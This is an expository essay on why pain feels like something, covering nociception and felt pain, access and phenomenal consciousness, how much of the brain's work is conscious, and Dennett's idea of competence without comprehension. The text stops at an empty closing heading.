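# Why pain feels like something: competence without comprehension, and whether consciousness is the brain's main activity or a side effect

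## What the question asks and the terms it uses

When a person touches a hot pan, the hand pulls back, the burn hurts, and the person then acts differently, for example by picking up a cloth before trying again. Philosophers of mind and pain researchers disagree about what the hurting adds to this sequence. Nerves detect the heat, muscles move the hand, and a change in the brain makes the person more careful next time. None of these steps obviously needs to feel like anything. Some people think the feeling makes the injury matter to the person. Others think the feeling has no effects, or that a full description of what pain does leaves nothing further to explain.

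Pulling away is the part of the response to pain that needs feeling least. Rapid withdrawal of a limb is a reflex that runs through the spinal cord, and anaesthetised animals still show it when something heats or presses the skin, according to studies collected in the review *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*. In *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023) examined recordings from volunteers given electric shocks to the sole of the foot, and found that a leg muscle responded between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the shock. The volunteers rated their pain afterwards, so the study didn't measure when they felt it. In *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010) heated people's skin with a laser and worked out that two sets of nerve fibres carry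 the signals for heat pain, one at about 13 metres per second and the other at about 0.8. The slow signal takes more than a second to travel a metre, so some of the pain from a burn must come later than the muscle response. If the feeling of pain affects behaviour, it probably affects the first jerk of the hand less than what the person does next.

### Three questions inside one

A common way to put the dispute is to ask whether consciousness is the brain's main activity or a side effect. That wording runs together three questions:

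- How much of the brain's work is conscious?
- Does feeling cause anything?
- Did natural selection favour feeling, or did feeling come along with something else?

Consciousness can be a small part of the brain's activity without being a side effect. Suppose the person feels only the hurt, out of everything the nervous system does between the touch and the use of the cloth. Very little of this activity is then conscious. But if the person now uses a cloth because of the hurt, the hurt has a large effect, and "side effect" would be a poor name for it.

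A trait can also have effects that it didn't evolve to have. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen in it. Selection favoured carrying oxygen, and the colour was a by-product. The colour still has effects, as when a parent sees red on a child's knee and fetches a plaster. Feeling might likewise have effects in an animal's life without selection ever having favoured it.

A trait's current function can also differ from the one it evolved for. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, give the example of the ostrich, whose ancestors flew. Its wing feathers no longer help it fly, but they may help with body temperature or display. Similarly, if selection favoured feeling in a distant ancestor, feeling could now have a different role, or a much smaller one.

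The questions are partly connected. Natural selection acts only on outward consequences, as Fitch and colleagues point out. So if feeling has never affected what animals do, selection cannot have favoured it for itself, and it can only have come with something that did have effects. In *Colin McGinn on the evolution of "knowledge"* (2026), a post on his site Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne thinks the historical question is open, because nobody knows whether consciousness is a direct product of selection or a by-product of evolution.

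### Feeling and access

The word "consciousness" also causes confusion because people use it for several things. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) called it a "mongrel concept" and distinguished two of its meanings.

*Phenomenal consciousness* is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as feeling the throb of a burn or smelling coffee. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity, and that people can only point to it with examples and rough synonyms. "Feeling" means the same thing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025), in *Pondering “consciousness”*, prefers "sentience" and regards "consciousness" as a weasel word, but "sentience" is also ambiguous, since some writers use it for something more basic, an animal's ability to sense whether its own states are good or bad.

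*Access consciousness* is the availability of information for use. Block calls a state access-conscious if its content is ready to be used as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. He does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

Feeling and access normally occur together when someone has a burn. The hand throbs, and the person can also reason from the fact that it is burnt, tell someone about it and decide to keep the hand away from the stove. Block thinks feeling and access can occur separately. In his example, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. For the opposite case, access without experience, he invented a patient to whom facts about an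 object simply occur, with no visual experience of it. He did not know of any real example. Fitch and colleagues treat it as an open question whether feeling and access ever occur separately. They may be two aspects of one biological process.

Block drew the distinction because he thought people kept making an unsupported inference about the function of feeling from cases such as *blindsight*. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have this condition. They say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they guess reliably whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. They do not go on to use that information in reasoning or planning. These patients lack both feeling and access, and because access is the availability of information for such uses, its absence is enough to explain the failure. The failure therefore does not show that feeling has the function of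 making information usable. Block allows that the loss of feeling might cause the loss of access, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but blindsight by itself does not establish it.

The same mistake is easy to make about pain. A person who feels a burn on the hand takes sensible care of it, while a person who hasn't noticed the burn doesn't. This comparison doesn't show whether the feeling or the access to information about the burn made the difference.

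### Nociception, pain and valence

Pain researchers distinguish pain from *nociception*, which the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli" (quoted in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*). A noxious stimulus is one that damages tissue or threatens to. Nociception can raise blood pressure or make a limb withdraw, but none of this implies that the animal feels pain.

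*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines *pain* as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or one that resembles such an experience. According to its notes, activity in sensory neurons is not enough on its own to infer pain.

Each can occur without the other. Thorell and colleagues counted 445 reflexes, 63 of which came with a rating too low to count as pain. *Pain Perception and Modulation* separates the two with the example of people who feel pain in a limb they no longer have. In ordinary speech, too, "pain" refers to the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* imagines a man who has something wrong in his thigh and a completely effective painkiller in his blood. Most people would say he is not in pain, although the condition of his thigh has not changed. If someone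 says their hand hurts and a doctor finds nothing wrong with it, they have no reason to take the statement back.

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the IASP definition requires a connection between pain and tissue damage and then allows pain without that connection. This objection to the link with damage does not imply that pain is the same as nociception.

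The question is why nociception, in at least some animals, leads to a felt state at all. Nerves could in principle detect damage, and brains could respond to it and learn from it, without the animal feeling pain. The question is put in terms of nociception because "why does pain feel like something?" can look empty if pain is an experience by definition. An unfelt pain would then not count as pain.

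*Valence* is the positive or negative value that a state has for the organism. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, provisionally defines it as the goodness or badness of psychological states. A burn has negative valence, and a warm bath usually has positive valence. Philosophers dispute whether a state has to be felt to have valence, and Mikhalevich keeps valence and feeling separate. If a brain could mark damage as bad without any feeling, the marking might have the effects that people attribute to the hurt.

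### Function now and function in evolution

The "function" of pain can mean two things. The *present function* of a trait is what it does for an organism during its lifetime. Its *evolutionary function* is the contribution to survival and reproduction that explains why the trait spread. Biologists also call these proximate and ultimate function. The heart's present function, for example, is to pump blood. Hearts were probably first favoured over simple pulsing tubes because they supplied oxygen and nutrients better, in animals that lived more than half a billion years ago. Physiologists can study the pumping directly, but biologists have to infer a trait's early history from fossils, which don't preserve feelings, and from comparisons between living species.

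Evidence about pain often bears on one sense of function more than the other. People with congenital insensitivity to pain suffer repeated burns, wounds and fractures, and without a protective environment they die young, as Plaghki and colleagues note. This is strong evidence that the system that produces pain has a present function, but less direct evidence about how that system evolved. It also does not show how much of the harm comes from the missing feeling and how much from other things these people lack, such as the nerve signals that normally lead to the feeling.

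An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. A trait can also persist by accident, or selection can put an old trait to a new use, which biologists call an exaptation. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. A *by-product*, such as the red colour of blood, is a trait that evolved because it came with something else that selection favoured. Mikhalevich, following the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, argues that explaining a by-product may require more than explaining an adaptation, because we have to identify what selection did favour and also show how the organism's development ties the by-product to it.

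An *epiphenomenon* is something that has causes but no effects. *Epiphenomenalism* is the view that brain activity produces feelings, but feelings have no effects. The term differs from "by-product", which describes how a trait arose rather than what it does. Blood's colour is a by-product but not an epiphenomenon, because people and other animals react to it. Everyday examples of strict epiphenomena are hard to find, because almost anything physical has some effect on something.

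Writers easily blur the two words. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes epiphenomenalism as the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity with no causal influence, then, in setting out a separate evolutionary view, uses "byproduct" for a trait that came along with complex brains. The same passage also distinguishes epiphenomenalism from a weaker claim, *conscious inessentialism*, which holds that most behaviour does not require consciousness. Block uses the example of a computer that runs on water. An electrical machine might carry out the same computations without water, but that doesn't mean the water in the hydraulic one does nothing. Similarly, feeling could be unnecessary in principle and still be part of how animals work.

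None of this explains how nerve cells produce a feeling, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the *hard problem* of consciousness. As Fitch and colleagues summarise him, the "easy" problems concern what a mind can do, such as telling colours apart or recalling a memory, and researchers can solve them by finding the mechanism. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. A neuroscientist might trace every signal from the scorched skin to the cloth, and someone could still ask why the process hurts. Chalmers argues for this gap partly by imagining philosophical zombies, creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. Harnad asks how and why animals feel the things they detect and react to, instead of only detecting and reacting. Fitch and colleagues are more hopeful. They compare consciousness with life, which once seemed to need a divine spark, and bet that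 it will become less mysterious as the biology improves. A convincing account of what feeling is for would explain why evolution kept it, but might still not explain how a brain produces it.

### The competence argument

Some answers start from what animals do not know. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Tallon-Baudry and Cleeremans (2025) take up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2020 question of how creatures get from doing things for reasons to having reasons for doing them. Moncoucy and colleagues suggest that feeling may first have evolved to carry rough information about how good or bad a state or an action was for the animal.

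The competence argument makes a similar claim about pain. An animal has to avoid injury but cannot understand that a burn can lead to infection or a broken leg to starvation, so it needs what Dennett called competence without comprehension, the ability to do the right thing without understanding why. Reflexes can deal with some dangers, but an animal that chooses between actions needs a signal that takes over its attention and moves it to act before it has worked out the consequences of the damage. According to the argument, felt pain is that signal, and it hurts because the feeling has to take the place of an understanding that the animal could not have evolved.

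## How much of the brain's work is conscious

If the competence argument is right, felt pain does one job in a nervous system that also keeps the body upright, times each breath and steers the eyes. That makes it doubtful that consciousness is the brain's main activity, but "main activity" has no fixed meaning until somebody says what to count. Researchers have counted neurons, measured how much sugar brain tissue burns, estimated how much information passes through a person, and looked for things people do without awareness. These methods compare what the brain does with and without consciousness, but don't measure consciousness itself.

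### Neurons

Most of the neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head, best known for coordinating movement. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, estimate that it has over 50 billion neurons, more than twice as many as the cerebral cortex. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the cortex at 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%.

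The usual total of about 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample only places the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. Another team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends the usual figure, although his group counted the women's brains. By any of these totals, the cerebellum has more than half of the neurons.

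A few people grow up without a cerebellum and can still feel pain. Leck and Pickett (2021), in *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis*, describe a 55-year-old accountant with back pain and a 70-year-old retired mechanic who went to an emergency department with headaches. Scans showed no cerebellar tissue in either patient, and both had normal sensation on examination. Both had slurred speech and lifelong trouble with balance, and the accountant had broken bones in falls. Fiez and Stoodley report that every well-studied case included problems with both movement and thinking, and they warn against the popular story that such people are unaffected. The two adults in *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) both had cognitive impairment, severe in one and mild in the other.

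A person without a cerebellum lacks more than half the usual number of neurons but can still report back pain. The cerebellum may still influence consciousness in people who have one. In an animal study, *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state*, researchers used light to activate one type of cerebellar neuron, and the animals came out of deep anaesthesia sooner. The cortex has 19% of the brain's neurons, but much of what it does is also unconscious, so 19% isn't the conscious share of the brain. The neuron counts support only the conclusion that feeling doesn't need most of the brain's neurons.

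### Energy

When people lose consciousness, their brains' sugar use falls by roughly half. In 1990, Pierre Maquet and colleagues found that it fell by about 44% in deep sleep but was close to the waking level in REM sleep, when people dream most vividly. In 1995, Michael Alkire and colleagues measured a fall of about 55% in volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol.

The figures are similar for patients who are awake after a brain injury but show no sign of awareness. According to the review *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness*, one group of researchers found that these patients' brains used 40–50% of the normal amount of sugar, and another found no more than 34%. Minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, used close to 50%. *Global glucose metabolism rate as diagnostic marker for disorder of consciousness* puts the threshold for regaining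 consciousness at 41% of normal metabolism in the cortex. The ranges overlap, so a reading between 40% and 50% doesn't show whether a particular patient is conscious.

Somewhere between a third and a little over half of the waking brain's energy consumption can continue without consciousness. The remainder is at most an upper limit on the energy consciousness uses, because anaesthetics also suppress a great deal of unconscious processing, and an injured brain has lost tissue that had many functions.

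An average for the whole brain also doesn't show where the loss occurs. *The Role of FDG PET Imaging for the Assessment of Vegetative State* reviews scans of unresponsive patients. In one group, metabolism was impaired in the thalamus and large parts of the cortex but largely preserved in the brainstem and cerebellum. This pattern fits the cases of people born without a cerebellum, and it suggests that consciousness depends more on which regions are active than on the brain's total energy use.

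### Information

The conscious share of the brain's work looks smallest when measured in bits. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second and that human behaviour uses about ten.

The input estimate starts from a cone cell in the eye, which can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has 6 million cones, so its capacity is about 1.6 billion bits per second. The output estimate uses an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is two words, or about ten characters, every second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit information at about the same rate.

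The typist's fingers do not limit the rate. Zheng and Meister also consider a champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded after looking at it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. Other tasks in their survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to 30 to 50 bits per second for recognising objects.

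The resulting ratio of a hundred million to one compares everything the eye could transmit with only the part of a typist's output that matters to the task, ignoring details such as how hard the typist hits the keys. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a further objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of the information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that the total would be far higher if it included the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from tripping.

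Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Kittens normally see stripes across all 180 degrees, so the change amounts to log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good reason to think that brains store little of what the eyes take in. It doesn't answer Sauerbrei's objection, because a body regaining its balance uses information it has no need to keep. If he is right, the conscious share is even smaller, since the ten bits would be a small part of the brain's output as well as of its input.

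The ten bits measure something closer to access than to feeling, which has no agreed unit of measurement. Zheng and Meister call the impression of seeing a whole meadow in sharp detail an illusion, because sharpness and colour vision fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. But if Block is right that people can experience more than they have access to, a test of what they can remember or type will miss some of what they feel.

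### Action without awareness

Some people can act on things they deny seeing. The blindsight patients in Block's discussion guessed only when asked, but the ability can go further. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described TN, a man who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain after two strokes. He walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any.

Researchers disagree about whether such patients really see nothing. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they have faint, degraded conscious vision and are cautious about reporting it. A cautious person with a vague impression answers no when asked "did you see anything?", but the impression still helps when they have to choose whether a line was vertical or horizontal. Some patients do mention a sense that something moved. But Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey had tested the patient GY in 1997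 with methods that separate sensitivity from caution. GY was still more sensitive when he had to choose between two alternatives than when he had to say whether a stimulus was there, a difference that caution alone doesn't explain.

Researchers look for similar effects in healthy people using *priming*, in which one stimulus, the prime, changes how someone responds to a later one. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed a number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, so that people didn't notice it, and then showed a second number that participants had to classify as larger or smaller than five. People answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the second. The effect lasts only briefly and speeds responses by a small fraction of a second. The main difficulty is showing that nobody saw the prime. Researchers often test awareness in a few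 trials and keep only the participants who score at chance. David Shanks pointed out in 2017 that some of those people will have seen the prime and just happened to score badly.

Priming studies that make bolder claims have been much harder to replicate. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, using infrared sensors to time the walking, and found no effect. In a second experiment, people walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to. The students in these studies could read the words and supposedly didn't notice their influence, so even a positive result would not have shown that unconscious perception controls walking.

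In *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005), Morsella wrote that complex behaviour, including the pursuit of goals, can happen without conscious guidance. He relied partly on social priming research like Bargh's. The evidence that people pursue goals unconsciously is much weaker than the evidence for unconscious reflexes, fine muscle control and quick effects of hidden stimuli.

### Two accounts of what the conscious part does

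If so much can happen unconsciously, the conscious part may do something that the rest cannot. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed one account of this, *global workspace theory*, in the 1980s, and Dehaene later developed it into a theory of the brain. It starts from the fact that many specialised processes run at the same time, such as analysing sounds, recognising faces and tracking where the limbs are. These processes compete to put their content into a shared workspace that can hold very little. The content that gets in becomes available to all the other processes at once, and according to the theory, this broadcast makes it conscious.

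Suppose a person is half listening to the radio and planning tomorrow's shopping when a smell of burning drifts in from the kitchen. At first, a few specialised processes may handle the smell without the person noticing it. Once it wins the competition, the person can name it, remember the toast and get up. The theory therefore predicts that a stimulus involves more of the brain when the person is conscious of it than when they are not. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* describes evidence of this kind from perception, anaesthesia and unresponsive patients.

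Broadcasting explains access well, because a person can use information that reaches memory, speech and planning. It also explains feeling only if access and feeling are the same thing, which Block denies.

Morsella agrees that conscious states bring together processes that would otherwise stay separate, but he thinks theories based on this idea don't say which combinations need consciousness. Brains combine plenty of information without it. For example, when a ventriloquist speaks, the sound comes from the ventriloquist's mouth, but the audience sees only the puppet's mouth move. They hear the voice come from the puppet and never notice a conflict.

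To find out why people feel some conflicts and not others, Morsella compares unfelt conflicts like this with felt ones, such as holding one's breath. He also contrasts felt conflicts with the pupil reflex, which is entirely unconscious.

The pupil reflex is quite elaborate, so simplicity doesn't explain why it needs no consciousness. The pupils respond to light, to arousal and to the distance at which the eyes focus. The two pupils stay the same size, so if someone covers one eye, the pupil of the other widens. Feedback adjusts the reflex all the time. Even comatose patients can have the reflex. A person may notice the scene getting slightly brighter or darker, but only after the pupils have changed.

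The pupil reflex does not conflict with a person's plans, because the muscles of the iris only set the size of the pupil and no plan requires them to do anything else. A swimmer under water, however, feels a growing urge to inhale. The muscles that would draw in the breath are *skeletal muscles*, the kind that people can move at will, and the swimmer plans to keep them still until reaching the surface. They cannot breathe in and hold still at once, and the right choice depends on something that does not affect the urge, namely that the swimmer would inhale water.

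Morsella proposes that conscious states let brain systems that serve different needs influence the skeletal muscles together. Without these states, he thinks, each system would act in isolation, and a swimmer underwater would either breathe in or keep holding their breath regardless of the other systems. He applies the same idea to someone carrying a scorching plate to the table. One system triggers an urge to let go, but the best action also depends on how bad the burn is, what the dish cost and how long the food took to cook.

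On this theory, consciousness is involved when separate systems push the skeletal muscles towards incompatible actions. Using those muscles is not enough by itself to make a process conscious. Ordinary breathing uses the same muscles that a swimmer uses to hold their breath, but people rarely notice it. Pulling a hand away from a hot pan also uses skeletal muscles, and the spinal cord can control that alone.

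Graziano and Morsella (2020) give consciousness a still smaller role in a later version, *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness*. In their account, it only holds urges, perceptions and memories together so that they can jointly affect what the person does next. Unconscious processes then choose the action. Consciousness does no reasoning and has no memory of its own. They compare it to a car window, which is passive but which the driver needs. In this theory the broadcast reaches only the systems that control skeletal muscle, whereas in global workspace theory it reaches many kinds of process and helps with learning, planning and self-monitoring.

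Their evidence includes anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand may grab somebody else's belongings or undo a button without the patient intending it. The movements are skilled but don't suit the situation, as the theory would predict for an action cut off from consciousness. But the brain damage behind the syndrome could also cut the hand off from information in ways unrelated to feeling. The swimmer's case has the same weakness. The swimmer both feels the urge to breathe and has access to the information that air is running out, and the contrast with the pupil doesn't show which of the two lets the swimmer follow the plan. Morsella allows that another mechanism might do the same job as feeling, and claims only that feeling is the one that happened to evolve in humans.

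### Whether the conscious part directs anything

The psychologists Peter Halligan and David Oakley argue that non-conscious systems in the brain produce everything a person is conscious of, including thoughts, feelings and the sense of having decided something. The same systems also make the decisions. In their view, people experience a kind of running personal story about the results, and this story does not control what the brain does. People often give sincere but false explanations of their own behaviour, as one would expect if the story came afterwards. This view is close to epiphenomenalism, although they think the story is useful because people can tell it to each other.

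*Unconscious and Conscious*, a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, replies that consciousness need not be powerless just because it comes from unconscious processes. If it comes from the brain at all, it must come from processes that are not already conscious, just as bread comes from ingredients that are not bread and still feeds people. Evidence that people are often wrong about why they acted also doesn't show that they always are. The post gives the example of someone reading an email with important news from a friend, where it is hard to believe that the reader's conscious understanding has nothing to do with what they do next.

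Halligan and Oakley can answer that non-conscious systems understood the email and produced both the reader's action and the reader's experience of understanding it. The example doesn't rule this out, but it still challenges their view, because people's mistakes about their own motives don't establish that view either. Those mistakes show that people are poor judges of what caused their actions. A feeling could cause an action even if the person then explained the action wrongly.

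Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as conscious. A tennis player decides in an instant where to send the ball, without stopping to observe the decision. Conscious Entities counts this decision as conscious because the player could become aware of it by attending to it, whereas no amount of attention would reveal how the visual cortex located the ball. The author suspects that Halligan and Oakley count only decisions that people are aware of making. Under that narrower definition, much more of what people do is unconscious.

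### Why the size of the share settles little

If a person uses a cloth because a burn hurts, the small conscious share of the brain's work has a large effect. Ten bits per second could also have a large effect. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister points out that the brain can change which ten bits it selects from moment to moment. A driver looks at the mirror, then at the speedometer, and uses different information each time. The swimmer's urge to breathe carries very little information, perhaps only how strong it is, but if Morsella is right, the swimmer's life may depend on feeling it.

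Finding that a large share of the brain's work is conscious would not show that consciousness has a function. Almost all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat, but the heat is a by-product of signalling, and blood has to carry most of it away. Even if every signal in the brain came with a feeling, it would still be unclear whether animals would behave differently without the feelings.

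## Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension

The competence argument implies that animals would behave differently without feelings. It starts from Daniel Dennett's idea of *competence without comprehension*, which recurs throughout *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), his book about how minds evolved. Dennett applied the idea to both animals and machines. It is about understanding, so using it to explain why pain hurts requires a further step.

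Dennett thought that understanding results from acquiring many competences. He told Big Think that people commonly assume the reverse. They send their children to university to acquire comprehension because they regard it as the source of competence, and they look down on drill and practice.

### Darwin and Turing

Dennett found the idea in the work of Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. In 1868 a critic named Robert MacKenzie complained that, according to Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) says MacKenzie described the theory correctly but was wrong to find it absurd. Animals vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations this can produce an eagle's eye, although no step in the process requires knowledge of optics.

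When Turing wrote in 1936, a computer was a person who did calculations, and many computers had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that the work didn't require them to know what arithmetic is. Each step depended only on the symbols in front of them and their current state of mind, so a machine with simple rules could do the same. To add 27 and 15, it needs a rule for writing 2 under the 7 and the 5 and carrying 1, but it doesn't need to know what a number is. As Dennett put it in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), Darwin and Turing had both discovered competence without comprehension.

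Darwin described how natural selection produces organisms without understanding them, and Turing described a machine that can do arithmetic without understanding it. An animal can be an example of both, since nothing that shaped its behaviour understood that behaviour, and the animal may not understand it either.

### Reasons that no mind represents

A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The reason is that a chick without rivals gets more food, but the chick doesn't need to know this. Dennett calls this kind of reason a *free-floating rationale*. It explains why the behaviour evolved, but no mind represents it, and neither does natural selection. He also compares the sieve with which a caddis fly larva catches food to a lobster trap. The two have similar features for similar reasons, but only the trap makers have thought about those reasons.

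Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near. The blog New Savanna (2015) quotes a 1983 passage in which Dennett wrote out the reasoning behind this display as if the bird were thinking it. The predator will soon find the chicks unless something distracts it. It would chase the parent if it expected to catch it, and it would expect that if the parent seemed unable to fly. The blog points out that Dennett didn't mean that the bird thinks any of this.

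Responses to injury have free-floating rationales too. A dog with a broken leg keeps its weight off the leg, which protects the bone while it heals, even though the dog knows nothing about healing.

*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* treats Dennett's way of talking about design as a useful shorthand for a long causal history, which may make it less odd to call something a reason when nobody has it. In the bird's case, parents that performed the display would have lost fewer chicks. That history explains why the display spread, but not what goes on inside the bird, which could be terrified or feel nothing during the performance.

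### Degrees of comprehension

Dennett's book gives a rule that researchers shouldn't credit an animal with comprehension if competence alone can explain what it does. In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck reads him as concluding that only humans genuinely comprehend. She also points out that any rule of this kind depends on strong assumptions about what minds exist and how they evolved.

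Dennett puts it less starkly in his reply, *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018). He recommends assuming at first that an animal lacks human-level comprehension, and describes comprehension as "partial and variable" even in humans. Children use words before they know what words are, and adults keep adjusting what they mean by them, mostly without noticing.

Dennett sorts minds into four classes, which he admits are caricatures. *Darwinian creatures* have fixed behaviour. *Skinnerian creatures* try things and repeat what works. *Popperian creatures* first test actions in an internal model, so a bad idea can fail there instead of injuring them. *Gregorian creatures* also have words and other thinking tools from their culture. Near a campfire, a Darwinian creature might recoil from the heat, and a Skinnerian one might get burnt once and then stay away. A Popperian creature could foresee that jumping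 over a log would land it in the embers. Only a Gregorian creature could hear from a neighbour that burns become infected. The classes rank ways of arriving at good behaviour, and we can't infer from a creature's class alone whether it feels the heat.

Dennett thinks comprehension is made from parts that comprehend nothing. Cells contain trillions of proteins that move, copy and join things without understanding, and together they carry out the other functions of life. He asks why comprehension should be the one exception. He also argues that the more competent a machine becomes, the less convincing it is to insist that the machine comprehends nothing. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a mind must understand fully or not at all, but it doesn't explain how the parts of a brain produce understanding.

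If comprehension comes in degrees, the claim that animals don't understand injury is too sweeping. A dog that avoids the stove that burnt it has learnt something true about the stove. *Popperian Dogs* refers to growing evidence that non-human animals make sophisticated decisions. The dog presumably lacks *declarative comprehension*, the ability to grasp a reason as a fact, such as that burns lead to infection, and to reason with it. The competence argument requires only that animals lack this kind of comprehension.

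### Why honey is sweet

In the 2009 talk *Cute, Sexy, Sweet, Funny*, Dennett says that honey tastes sweet because humans evolved to like it, whereas most people would say that they like it because it is sweet. Sugar is rich in energy, so humans evolved to detect and like it, and sweetness came with the brain wiring that does this. Studying glucose molecules would never show why they taste sweet, because the explanation is in the brain.

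The wiring can also respond to things it didn't evolve for. Dennett's example is chocolate cake, which appeals to our sweet tooth more strongly than the foods our sweet tooth evolved for. He compares this to an experiment by the biologist Niko Tinbergen, in which gull chicks pecked harder at a bigger, more orange version of the spot on a gull's beak.

Dennett (2015), in *How our Belief in Qualia Evolved, and Why We Care so much*, argues that honey is sweet because we like it, but that its sweetness is still a real property, defined only by its effect on a certain kind of animal. He gives the example of rubies, which were red before colour vision evolved in the sense that a person who travelled back in time would have seen them as red.

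Bitterness works in the opposite direction and is closer to pain. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill notes in a handout that bitterness seems innately aversive. Rats that taste quinine gape, rub their chins and flail their forelimbs. Plant-eating animals meet more poisons in their food, and they are more sensitive to bitterness but also more tolerant of it. The tolerance makes sense because they would starve if they refused everything bitter.

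### The inversion applied to pain

The claim about honey can be applied to pain in the same reversed form. On this view, burns hurt because people evolved to avoid being burnt, although people would say that they avoid hot pans because burns hurt. Heat is not painful in itself, so we have to look for the reason it hurts in the nervous system of the animal that touches something hot.

The inversion explains why pain usually accompanies harm. In a passage that Clatterbuck quotes from the 2017 book, Dennett says that creatures born with a tendency to flee good things and approach bad ones "soon eliminate themselves". The inversion also leads us to expect mismatches, as with the chocolate cake. Chilli causes a burning feeling without burning the mouth, because it activates the same receptors as heat. A dose of X-rays can damage the skin without hurting at the time, and our ancestors had no X-ray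 machines, so they could not have evolved to avoid them.

The need to avoid harm doesn't explain why avoiding it has to feel like anything. Many bacteria swim towards sugar because they need energy, and a child wants honey for much the same evolutionary reason. Few people think that sugar tastes sweet to a bacterium, so something other than the need for energy has to explain why the child experiences sweetness. Similarly, the need to avoid damage would explain an unfelt alarm just as well as it explains a felt one.

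Dennett uses two inversions that are easy to confuse. The talk is about the order of events in evolution. Sweetness didn't exist before a liking for it evolved. This leaves open why a child who tastes honey reaches for another spoonful. The child may well do so because of the taste, even though the taste exists only because sugar was useful to the child's ancestors.

Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, also reverses the apparent order of events within a single experience. An adult who sees a baby has urges to cuddle and protect it, and expects to have those urges. According to Dennett, finding the baby cute consists in having these expectations, but the adult takes the cuteness for a property of the baby that causes the urges. Dennett models this on the philosopher David Hume's account of causation, in which people who have often seen one event follow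 another come to expect the second when they see the first, and mistake their expectation for something they see in the world. *Strange inversions* summarises Dennett's general claim that sweetness and cuteness seem to be causes but are effects, a shorthand for whole sets of dispositions to react.

Someone can accept the evolutionary inversion and reject the one modelled on Hume. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Schliesser*, agrees that Hume's inversion is "quite different in structure" from Darwin's and Turing's. The competence argument needs the hurt to make the animal act. The evolutionary inversion is compatible with this, but the one modelled on Hume may not be, because the urge to protect a burnt hand might come first, and the painfulness might be how a person registers that urge.

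Pain also fits Hume's model less neatly than cuteness does. People think of cuteness as being in the baby, but they feel the pain from a hot pan in their hand. If there is a mistake here, it must be about what the pain does rather than which object has it. Dennett does seem to suspect a mistake of this kind. He quotes with approval the philosopher David Baßler, who suggests that people care so much about such properties because the properties seem to cause all our behaviour, so that it seems nobody would scream without feeling the painfulness of a pain. This explains why pain *seems* to make people scream without conceding that it does.

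### What other people add to the idea

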